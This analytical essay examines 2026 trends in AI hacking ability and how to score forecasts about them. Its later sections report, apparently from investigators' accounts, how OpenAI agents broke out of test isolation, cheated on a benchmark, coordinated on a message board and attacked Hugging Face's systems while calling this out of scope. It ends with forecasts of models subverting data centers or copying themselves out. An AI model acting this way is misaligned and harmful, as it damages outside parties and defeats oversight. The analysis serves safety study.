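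The standard of proof also changes. OpenAI "treated" a model as High in February, which may have been a precaution rather than a finding. In August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it said it could not rule out Critical, and in September it said that Astra met the threshold. A question asking whether OpenAI would rate a model Critical by 31 August 2026 would have resolved No because the deadline fell one day before the September announcement, even though the company had been preparing for that possibility for more than three weeks.

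OpenAI can also change the framework while a forecast is open. In the AI 2025 survey, the median forecast was a 40% chance that the company's rating for persuasion would rise from Medium to High. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, so the question was never resolved. Smaller revisions can also matter. OpenAI updated some of the alignment evaluations in its GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) 19 days after release, according to the card's change notes. A question that depends on a figure in such a document should specify which version counts.

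Incentives could bias the ratings in either direction. A higher rating brings expensive safeguards and delays, which gives a company a reason to rate its models too low. But a company might also rate a model too high because announcing an exceptionally powerful model attracts attention. Epoch AI suspects that the survey's respondents overestimated how reluctant OpenAI would be to report higher risks. The Astra rating probably wasn't just publicity, since OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards, but the rating could still be inaccurate.

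A rating also covers only one company's models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026, five months before OpenAI rated any model Critical. OpenAI's ratings show only when OpenAI reached a decision about its own model, which may be some time after the ability first appeared elsewhere.

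## Deciding whether the 2026 models broke the trend

A "Critical" rating shows that a model has passed some level, but not whether progress sped up. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above AISI's trend line. The three main explanations each predict something different about later models.

| Explanation | What later models should do |
|---|---|
| The old trend continued, and the April results were luck or bad measurement | Fall back to the old line |
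| Progress made a single jump | Stay above the old line by about the same number of months |
| A steeper trend began | Pull further away from the old line |

Two models from the same month can't show which is right, because measuring a slope requires models from different dates. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability, shows a change that couldn't have been confirmed from the first reasoning model alone. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

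### A test in five steps

1. Fit the trend using only models released before the ones in question. Including Mythos Preview would pull the line toward it and hide part of the gap.
2. Calculate a prediction interval, which is the range where the next model should land if nothing has changed.
3. Check whether the new models fall outside it.
4. Repeat the test with a measure that uses different tasks.
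5. Wait for the next few releases and compare them with the table above.

For step 2, it helps to work with the logarithm of the time horizon, which turns an exponential trend into a straight line. The interval for a new model released at time t* is

ŷ ± k · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here ŷ is the line's value at t*, n is the number of earlier models, tᵢ are their release dates and t̄ is the average of those dates. s is the typical scatter of those models around the line, and k sets how cautious the test is. The interval widens as t* moves further from the earlier data.

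Suppose eight earlier models were released two months apart, with a scatter of half a doubling around the trend line. A new model arrives four months after the last of them, and the line predicts a horizon of 40 minutes. The 90% interval then runs from about 16 to 100 minutes, and the 95% interval from about 13 to 126. A two-hour horizon would break the trend under the 90% interval but not under the 95% interval.

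AISI had already done step 1, because it fitted its trend, a doubling every 4.7 months, before it tested the two new models. Its leave-one-out check gave doubling times of 4.1 to 5.0 months. Growth at those rates from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would reach 38 to 46 minutes by April 2026. That range is too narrow to be a prediction interval, because it includes uncertainty about the slope but not the scatter of individual models around the trend.

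Step 5 also protects against false alarms. With a 90% interval, about one model in 20 will land above the range by chance even if the trend never changes. Across ten releases, the chance of at least one false alarm is roughly 40%.

### How far above its trend AISI found the new models

AISI described Mythos Preview in stronger terms over time. In April, its first summary reported "continued improvement" on CTF challenges and "significant improvement" on simulated attacks. In May, AISI was still unsure whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were an isolated break from its trend or the start of a faster one. By July, it was calling them some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing.

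AISI's July post *More compute, more capability* puts the 80% horizon of the best models at roughly two hours, with the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens. Extending the old trend from Sonnet 4.5 gives about 40 minutes for April. Two hours is 1.6 doublings above that, or about seven months of progress at the old rate.

This estimate is rough because it starts from a single model and AISI doesn't name the model behind the two-hour figure. It is still probably a better guide than Mythos Preview's perfect results on six long tasks, which would suggest a much bigger jump.

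### Epoch's index of hacking ability

Step 4 needs a second measure. One is the Cyber-ECI, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) introduced in June. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build exploits.

No single benchmark works for the whole period, because recent models get nearly everything right on the easy ones and older models get nearly everything wrong on the hard ones. An index gets around this by estimating each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. A simplified version of the relationship is

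expected score = m / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores rise with ability, and m is the highest possible score. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the published scores at once. This method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks.

Setting m, the maximum achievable score, sometimes requires judgement. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch that 60–70% of the flaws in the benchmark were probably exploitable, so Epoch set the maximum at 65%. Mythos Preview's score of 17% is about 27% of that maximum. Any maximum of 50% or more gave similar results.

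Scores on the index had risen in a straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months). Both intervals exclude zero, but they may not account for how far ordinary models fall from the line, so they aren't necessarily prediction intervals.

The Cyber-ECI is also only partly independent of AISI's results, because it includes AISI's CTF tasks and cyber ranges. But much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from three other benchmarks: ExploitGym, ExploitBench and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 cryptocurrency contracts that people had exploited in real life. I think the index reasonably supports a break, though less strongly than a fully separate test would.

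Epoch later added GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also far above the line. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) said Mythos and Sol seemed like "a break in the trend". Because Sol came from a second company, the jump was less likely to be peculiar to Anthropic or to how people had tested one model.

### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected organizations through Project Glasswing, an effort to secure important software. Skeptics replied that GPT-5.5 was about as good and that its launch had not caused a catastrophe.

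They had some evidence for the first point. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, and that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on some CTF tasks. AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10 as well.

Epoch gives two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked similar. First, some of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing participants received in April was much stronger. Second, many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, so both models scored close to the maximum. The gap became visible when harder benchmarks such as ExploitGym and ExploitBench came out.

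Saturation can also make a jump look bigger than it is, which is a good reason to distrust a very long time horizon for Mythos Preview. But saturation doesn't explain the model's lead on ExploitGym, where its score was far below the maximum.

An exact match between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have shown only that Anthropic wasn't alone, since both models could still have been far above the old trend. The skeptics' better argument is that GPT-5.5 was only about three months ahead of that trend on Epoch's index, and perhaps as little as one. Anyone who looked at GPT-5.5 alone could reasonably have concluded that the old trend was continuing.

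The skeptics also get some support from METR's software tasks, where including Mythos Preview barely changed the doubling time. But one extra point rarely moves a fitted line much. The result is compatible with steady progress in software, and it is weak evidence about hacking.

The absence of a catastrophe is even weaker evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access to their models' strongest hacking abilities, so few attackers could have used them.

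### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The evidence for a jump is much stronger in building exploits than in finding flaws. When Epoch reviewed the evidence in June, there was no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so both sides had to rely on what happened when companies used the model.

Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. This may mean that the models' ability to find flaws jumped too, but it could also reflect more searching. Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free usage, and companies that search far more code will find more flaws even with an older model.

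The best-known counterexample is curl, a widely used program for transferring data whose code has been inspected unusually closely. Its maintainers had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than earlier tools.

Epoch takes this as a sign that earlier AI tools were already very good at finding flaws. Another possible explanation is that curl had few flaws left. In that case, even a much better model would have found very little, and the result would not generalize to less carefully checked software.

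The startup AISLE also reported that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. This weakens the claim that only a very advanced model could have found them. But recognizing a flaw that someone has already found may be much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

Companies in Project Glasswing were more impressed. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as equal to elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in) in under three weeks. That claim covered OpenAI's models too, so it isn't evidence for Mythos Preview in particular. Anthropic had given these companies free access, so they were not fully neutral.

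An internal Anthropic test comes closer to a direct comparison, although it also measures exploitation. Models had to find a flaw in open-source software and at least make the program crash. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7%, and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, 80%. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.8 is clear, but modest compared with its lead in building exploits.

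The two skills are connected, because an AI that can build a working exploit can prove that a suspected flaw is real. Epoch therefore thinks Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered. These advantages can save security teams a lot of time even if the model finds no more flaws.

A forecast about "AI hacking ability" could therefore have underestimated growth in one skill and been about right for the other. Faster exploit-building also gives defenders less time to install a fix once a flaw becomes known.

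### Token budgets and scaffolds

AISI's July post reports that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a token budget of 50 million per task than with 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would shorten it to about 2.9 months.

At the larger budget, the best models' horizon rises from roughly two hours to 14 hours. Charting older models' low-budget scores alongside newer models' high-budget scores would therefore create a false break in the trend. AISI used the same budget cap for every model in its horizon estimates, so a larger budget can't explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend.

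This problem affects cyber ranges more, because long tasks need more tokens. No model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. If testers had raised the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens in the month a new model came out, the first complete run could have looked like a leap in the model's ability.

A better scaffold can have the same effect. Epoch's index is especially vulnerable to this because it combines scores from companies and researchers with different setups. When OpenAI changed its CTF setup between o3 and GPT-5, Epoch entered the old and new versions as separate benchmarks, so the change itself didn't count as progress. Epoch can't make that correction when a developer improves its scaffold without saying so.

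### Checkpoints and release dates

Developers often keep training a model after outsiders first test it, which is how Mythos Preview came to have two sets of results on The Last Ones. A fair trend uses the same rule to choose which version of each model to count, such as always using the one customers first received. Taking the best of several checkpoints for Mythos Preview but the only available one for older models would exaggerate the jump.

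The date assigned to a model can also mislead. Trend lines usually plot a model at its release or announcement, which may be months after the developer had a working version. A constant delay moves the whole line without changing its slope, but if companies start to hold models back for longer, progress measured by public dates will look slower than it is.

For example, Epoch estimates that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of trend in April. If Anthropic had announced the same model 4 months later, it would have been only 3 months ahead.

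Such a delay occurred with Astra, which OpenAI was already assessing almost four weeks before its release. OpenAI said Astra played no part in the Hugging Face incident in July, which involved an unreleased model more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI must therefore have had at least one other strong model that the public trend didn't include.

### What the autumn releases add

If Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the old line in April, the old line would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early November. Under the first explanation, the best models at that point should have been about as good as Mythos Preview, but GPT-6 Astra was already much better in September.

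The clearest comparison is CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Irregular confirmed to Epoch that results from different labs are comparable.

| Model | Released or announced | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 29% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 59% |

Astra's score on ExploitGym was also more than double Mythos Preview's, though the two may have been tested under different conditions. Together these results make it hard to argue that the April models were a fluke. This evidence would be weaker if Mythos Preview's true lead was only 3 months, the bottom of Epoch's interval. The old trend would then have reached Mythos Preview's level by July, and ordinary progress could explain part of Astra's advantage.

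Telling a single jump from a steeper trend is harder. On CyScenarioBench, Astra scored 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol two months earlier. But Mythos 5 had already scored 37%, so the best score rose by 22 points in about three months, which is slower than the comparison with Sol suggests. On the Zero Energy range, AISI has published results only for OpenAI's models, though it expects to test other labs' models later. Until it does, we can't tell whether Mythos 5 would have solved the range months before Astra.

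Even so, the best scores on CyScenarioBench seem to be rising faster. The record rose by about 0.17 log-odds a month from April to June and 0.32 from June to September. This fits a steeper trend, but it is based on three models and ten scenarios.

Astra's general ability rose much less sharply than its hacking ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 on Epoch's general index, 4 points above Sol. At the usual 14 points a year, a 4-point gain takes a little over three months. Astra's took about two, which is close to the usual pace given the uncertainty in each score. Either hacking sped up more than other skills, or a modest general improvement was enough to get past obstacles that had stopped earlier models in long attacks.

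The autumn results fit a steeper trend slightly better than a single jump, mainly because a different company produced another large gain within five months of the first. The NCSC called the December result a "major step change", which fits either explanation.

The next few models could settle whether the 2026 models broke the trend, if testers can still measure them. ExploitBench was one of the benchmarks that most clearly showed Mythos Preview's lead, but OpenAI has already reported a perfect score on it for Astra. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to last for years now saturate "in months". A useful next test would run Mythos Preview, Astra and their successors on the same new tasks, with the same budget and scaffold.

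Whether the trend broke also affects what the lag of open models means. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3, the best open model on the Cyber-ECI, level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. If the trend has become steeper, the same lag in months means a larger gap in ability, and defenders should expect bigger changes each time open models catch up.

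## Separating surprise at ability from surprise at behaviour

Trends in hacking ability measure what models can do, but a real incident can also depend on what they tend to do. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on a benchmark. People might be surprised that the models could do this, or that they did it at all. Only surprise at their ability suggests that forecasts of hacking ability were too low.

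### Two ways to arrive at 1%

The probability of an event like this is a product:

P(event) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries)

The chance that a model tries to attack without permission depends mostly on its disposition, and the chance that it succeeds depends mostly on its capability. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, both put the chance of a successful attack of this kind at 1%. Ana thinks models very rarely attack without permission but are good at it. Ben thinks a model may well try but will almost certainly fail.

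| | Chance it tries | Chance it succeeds if it tries | Chance of the event | Chance of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| Ben | 50% | 2% | 1% | 49% |

If the event happens, both get the same terrible Brier score of 0.98. But Ana should mostly change her mind about how models behave, and Ben about what they can do. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which shows how much of the surprise comes from each factor. For Ana:

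log₂(1/0.01) = log₂(1/0.02) + log₂(1/0.5)

6.6 bits ≈ 5.6 bits + 1 bit

One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. About 85% of Ana's surprise is about behaviour, while about 85% of Ben's is about ability.

Investigators can use the last column of the table. Ana expects one failed attempt for every success, while Ben expects 49. If a search of old records finds a failed attempt, Ben's view explains it much better than Ana's.

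Success also depends on the target. A break-in may mean the model was better than expected or the defenses were worse, and the formula doesn't separate these two explanations.

Both forecasters were thinking about a single occasion, but a developer may run a model thousands of times. If a model tries in one run in a thousand and succeeds in one try in ten, then 10,000 runs give

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 expected event

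If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one event is about 63%. With 100 runs it would be about 1%. Someone could therefore be right about both the model's ability and its disposition and still be badly surprised, because they didn't know how many copies were running.

### Questions to ask after an incident

1. Which abilities did the event require?
2. Which of them had someone published evidence for before that date?
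3. What had the developer told the model to do, and which refusals and filters had it reduced?
4. Had models tried something similar before and failed? A failed attempt shows disposition without ability.
5. How many runs were there, and could they affect one another?

Answering the second and fourth questions requires knowing when the evidence came out, because evidence that came out after the event can help explain it but can't show that anyone should have expected it.

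### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cyber evaluations after a pause |
| 8 July | The isolation around the tests fails, and agents reach the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to Hugging Face |
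| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their findings |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an AI agent system had carried out from start to finish. The public didn't learn who was behind it until five days later. Hugging Face didn't know which model the "attacker" had used, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. The company also said the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting.

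On that reading, a person had presumably sent the agents to attack Hugging Face, so the chance that they would try was close to 100% and the only lesson was about ability. OpenAI then announced that nobody had told the agents to go near Hugging Face, which added a lesson about behaviour but left the evidence about ability unchanged.

Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI was running both on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 exploit-building tasks.

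### What the agents were after

OpenAI (2026) wrote in July that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had gone to extreme lengths to reach a narrow testing goal. By this account, the models broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's answers.

OpenAI's later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), still treats cheating as a main cause but adds three others: the agents kept working on tasks that looked impossible, communicated with one another without permission, and took on one another's goals. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before.

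Three outside researchers, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also studied the agents' reasoning. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. Of these, 97 showed interest in how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked or in getting access to it, 89 showed interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, and only 21 mentioned helping the other agents. The scorer seemed to be the main reason for joining for about 60% of the agents, compared with roughly 30% for solutions and records.

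This differs from OpenAI's first account, because many agents already had the answers. They had worked out the correct flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this. The agents could have submitted their flags for full marks, so they gained nothing by attacking Hugging Face.

The difference helps predict when an agent will stop. An agent trying to find an answer has a reason to stop once it finds one. These agents were trying to satisfy a nonexistent judge that they had inferred from the ExploitGym paper, so they had no clear point at which to stop.

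In their reasoning, the agents also described their actions as outside their task. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent: "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering (tricking people into giving access). But ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. At most six considered alerting a human, and none tried.

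The evidence on motive has several weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and the researchers didn't have time to check the 100 classifications in detail. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the researchers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

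A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its actions, but there is some reason to take it seriously in this case. The agents worked hard on ways to alter the record of their actions because they thought the scorer would read it. If they had also been writing their reasoning for an audience, they would probably have tried to disguise it too, but they showed little interest in doing so.

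### What they were told, and what was switched off

The ExploitGym instructions told each agent to attack one program through one specified flaw, and warned that other approaches would fail. Attacking Hugging Face went against these instructions, so a vague prompt does not explain it.

However, OpenAI had removed much of what normally restrains its models. It ran the tests without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, the system prompt (standing instructions) that its public products use, or the monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol was otherwise the ordinary public model, and Wijk and colleagues understood that the research model was not built to be dangerous or to comply with every request.

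After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. According to OpenAI, the rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt. In the earlier example, a 100-fold drop would cut the expected number of events in 10,000 runs from 1 to 0.01, with no change in ability. This is good news for ordinary users, but it also means that the model's disposition varies with the software and prompt it runs with.

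The other agents also made a large difference. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined the attack, which is at most 3.5% if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But among the 533 agents already active on the message board before the attack, more than 90% joined. An estimate from isolated runs would have been far too low for agents that could see hundreds of others taking part.

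The runs were therefore not independent, so the simple multiplication doesn't work. One agent's discovery made it easier for the others to succeed, and its example made them more likely to try. When this happens, a few attempts can lead to no others or to hundreds.

### Earlier attempts

OpenAI reports that two months earlier, on 8 May, it unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent looked for a solution for a long time and eventually tried, without success, to get around the block on internet access.

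By 26 May other agents had managed it, and an internal team noticed some of this activity around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorized communication both became more frequent over one training run that contributed to the research model. Training had rewarded some of the cheating, which may have made it more likely.

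Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that these signs were "not that hidden". This is a fair criticism of OpenAI, which had the records, though some of the analysis came only after the incident. By late May, OpenAI had seen enough to know that some agents would break rules to finish a task. A forecaster inside the company who still gave a 2% chance of an attempt during a large test would have been ignoring good evidence.

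Outsiders had much less evidence. They knew that AI systems had been finding unintended ways to score well for at least a decade, but they didn't have OpenAI's training records. Even AISI's finding that all five models it studied had tried to cheat on cyber tests came out on 21 July, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). OpenAI made its announcement the same day, so the finding wasn't a public warning before the event.

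The tendency to break out also appeared in more than one model. GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another internal model, from the same family as Astra, obtained administrator credentials inside OpenAI during a separate test.

### Should people have seen it coming?

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI wrote that the details would have been hard to predict, but the models' ability was not surprising. It found their behaviour notable, because they did something that would have been a serious crime for a person, just to cheat on a benchmark.

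The attack required the agents to find, exploit and combine at least three previously unknown flaws. Several independent tests had already shown leading models doing these things, so it was reasonable to expect that such a model, with its safeguards off, could carry out an attack of this kind.

For the second step, Epoch cites ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's cyber ranges and two of Irregular's tests. AISI had found that Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, in attacks that would take human experts several working days. Irregular had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could discover new flaws in widely used software and mobile devices.

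Checking the abilities one by one gives a mixed result.

| What the attack required | Public evidence before 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Building exploits for real software | Strong: Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym |
| Finding unknown flaws in real software | Good: reports from companies using Mythos Preview |
| Carrying an intrusion through many steps | Good, but on ranges with no active defenders |
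| Attacking real organizations | Partial: in the 2025 espionage campaign, people did some of the work |
| Doing all of this in one operation without human direction | None among the tests Epoch cites |
| Pooling the work of hundreds of agents | None among the tests Epoch cites |

One objection is that Epoch already knew the outcome when it wrote and hadn't published a probability for such an attack beforehand. Hindsight makes it easy to pick out the results that pointed toward success and pass over the others. On 7 July, a skeptic could have pointed out that Mythos Preview solved only 5% of ExploitGym with standard protections on, and that AISI's ranges had nobody defending them.

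Some of Epoch's evidence was also very new. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so public test results for it could have been only days old when the agents reached the internet. But Epoch's argument doesn't depend on those results, because the results for Mythos Preview came out between April and June, and Epoch had described that model's jump in ability before the incident. Hindsight is therefore a reason to doubt Epoch's level of confidence more than its conclusion.

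Another objection is that the research model did most of the work, and nobody outside OpenAI had seen a test result for it. Epoch can reply that a model at least as able as the public ones should be able to do whatever they can. That reply is reasonable if the public models could have done the same work, but the incident doesn't show that they could. GPT-5.6 Sol made up only about 5% of the agents and had help from the rest. When AISI later tested it alone on Zero Energy, the hardened range, it failed every attempt.

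The research model also seems to have been unusually persistent. The outside researchers call it the "highly-persistent internal model", which is OpenAI's name for it. Persistence is partly a disposition, but it also makes success more likely, because an agent that keeps going for days gets more tries. A standard benchmark with a two-hour limit would mostly miss this.

The last two rows of the table raise a more serious problem. The published tests showed the necessary abilities one at a time, and an agent that can do each part may still fail at the whole, because each part is another chance to fail.

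The number of agents works in the opposite direction. Suppose a single agent had only a 1% chance of completing the attack. With 700 independent agents, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

The real agents were not independent because they shared discoveries, but sharing probably helped them more than it hurt. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. If so, tests of single agents would understate what the group could do. A successful attack would then have been easier to foresee for anyone who knew that thousands of agents were running and might find a way to cooperate, but very few people outside OpenAI could have known that.

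The evidence therefore supports Epoch's claim that an attack like this was within reach of leading models in July 2026, but not the stronger claim that one agent acting alone would probably have succeeded.

Whether the ability was foreseeable also depends on when the forecast was made. Epoch says both that the ability was no surprise and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol broke the earlier trend. Both can be true, because someone extending the trend in January 2026 would have expected less ability by July, while someone who had read the test results from April and May would have expected roughly what happened. The tests had already provided evidence that hacking ability had grown faster than forecast, and the incident added little to it.

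Epoch's view of the choice needs more qualification. AI models had cheated on hard tests before, and OpenAI had seen recent examples. These agents were willing to go further than before, including knowingly attacking another company. That was probably the bigger surprise for outsiders, but anyone at OpenAI who had followed the events of May and June may have been more surprised by the scale than by the choice.

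### Why ability and behavior are hard to separate

A model's tendency can go unnoticed while the model lacks the ability to act on it. The agent that tried to break out of its test on 8 May failed and left a small trace in the records. There was no international incident until July, when agents succeeded in breaking out. Someone who watched only for incidents would wrongly conclude that models had suddenly started trying to break out in July.

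Ability can also affect how often a model tries, because an agent may not attempt a plan it expects to fail. Suppose a new model is ten times as likely to succeed as the old one, and tries ten times as often because the plan now looks worthwhile. Incidents would become 100 times as common. An observer who knew only about the tenfold gain in ability would attribute the other factor of ten to worse values, when the model might just have a better idea of its own chances.

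A lack of ability can have the same effect. The agents on the message board were mostly stuck on tasks that no model had solved, some of which were probably impossible. A model that could honestly solve more of the solvable ones would have less reason to cheat on them, even with the same disposition.

A test can measure a model's ability only if the model attempts the tasks. Some of the low scores on ExploitGym came partly from models that refused tasks or stopped early. Reducing refusals gives a better measure of ability, but it also changes the model's behavior, so what the model then does unprompted is a poor guide to how the public version would act. This limitation applies to the Hugging Face agents, whose refusals had been reduced.

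It is also hard to say what counts as a choice when the test asks for hacking. OpenAI had told the agents to break into something, and they broke into something else. That is a smaller step than hacking would be for an agent helping someone with a spreadsheet. The failed attempt of 8 May is so informative partly because nobody had mentioned hacking to that agent.

Sometimes a model may attack a real system by mistake rather than by choice. Willison (2026) quotes an account of another test, in which the name of a made-up target happened to match a real web address. The model treated the real website as part of the simulation and attacked it. A mistake of this kind is evidence of ability and poor test design, but it shows very little about disposition. OpenAI treats the incidents in its partners' tests as separate from the one at Hugging Face.

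Other cases fall in between. In an AISI test that ended on 28 July, agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs, though their most serious attempts failed. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents were allowed to use the internet and weren't specifically told not to use social engineering, and some prompts were faulty. AISI couldn't be certain when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The Hugging Face case is clearer because many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope and then joined it.

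## Scoring what forecasters said about how models would behave

Safety researchers have also predicted how models would tend to behave, usually with fewer numbers than in the forecasts of ability. One old and very general prediction is that a system trained to earn a high score will find ways to get it without doing the work.

### Chasing the score

Amodei, Olah and colleagues described this problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) and called it reward hacking. They imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. They expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex. They gave no date or rate, so a scorer can check only the direction of the change.

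The forecast was right about the direction, since every model in AISI's July study tried to cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and serves as a shortcut to the goal. The forecast could have failed, since better training might have removed this behaviour by now, but it was hard to get wrong because it gave no rate.

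The prediction that cheating would become more common has less support. AISI found no clear trend between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the way a developer trains a model matters a lot. A more capable model can still do more damage each time it cheats.

AI 2027 gave dates for when models would deceive the people who judge their work. In late 2025, its fictional model Agent-1 hides evidence that it failed a task to get better ratings, though only in a few staged demonstrations. In April 2027, a later model, Agent-3, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make weak results look exciting. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data. Up to that point in the story, no model breaks into an outside company on its own initiative.

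### Able to spread, or inclined to?

In January 2027 the scenario's safety team tests another model, Agent-2, and finds that if it escaped and "wanted" to survive and replicate, it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. AI 2027 adds that these results show only capability, "not whether it would 'want' to do this", so the passage makes no prediction about Agent-2's disposition.

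Romeo Dean's security forecast for AI 2027 gives probabilities for three outcomes:

- Partial subversion: the AI controls enough computers to run work that nobody monitors. People either don't know, or can't regain control without shutting the computers down entirely.
- Full subversion: the AI controls a whole cluster of computers, including the controls for switching it on and off, so people would have to intervene physically.
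- Self-exfiltration: the AI copies itself to storage outside the buildings where its overseers meant it to stay.

The figures below are for the best model inside OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company.

| Date | Partial subversion | Full subversion | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| April 2027 | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| August 2027 | 30% | 10% | 4% |
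| December 2027 | 80% | 50% | 30% |

These are the probabilities that a model would succeed if it tried. If a model in December 2027 had a 5% chance of trying to take over part of its data center, the chance that it tried and succeeded would be 0.05 × 0.8 = 4%. Dean also doesn't specify whether a figure covers one attempt or many. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about 40% over 50 independent attempts.

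### The poll behind the numbers

Dean based these probabilities partly on a poll of ten security specialists at an online workshop in January 2025. The group estimated that to take full control of its own server, an AI would need to be able to complete hacking tasks that would take a top five-person team about 271 days. To copy itself out of the data center, it would need to complete tasks that would take such a team about 303 days. Both estimates are for a data center built to resist state-sponsored groups with budgets of up to $10 million.

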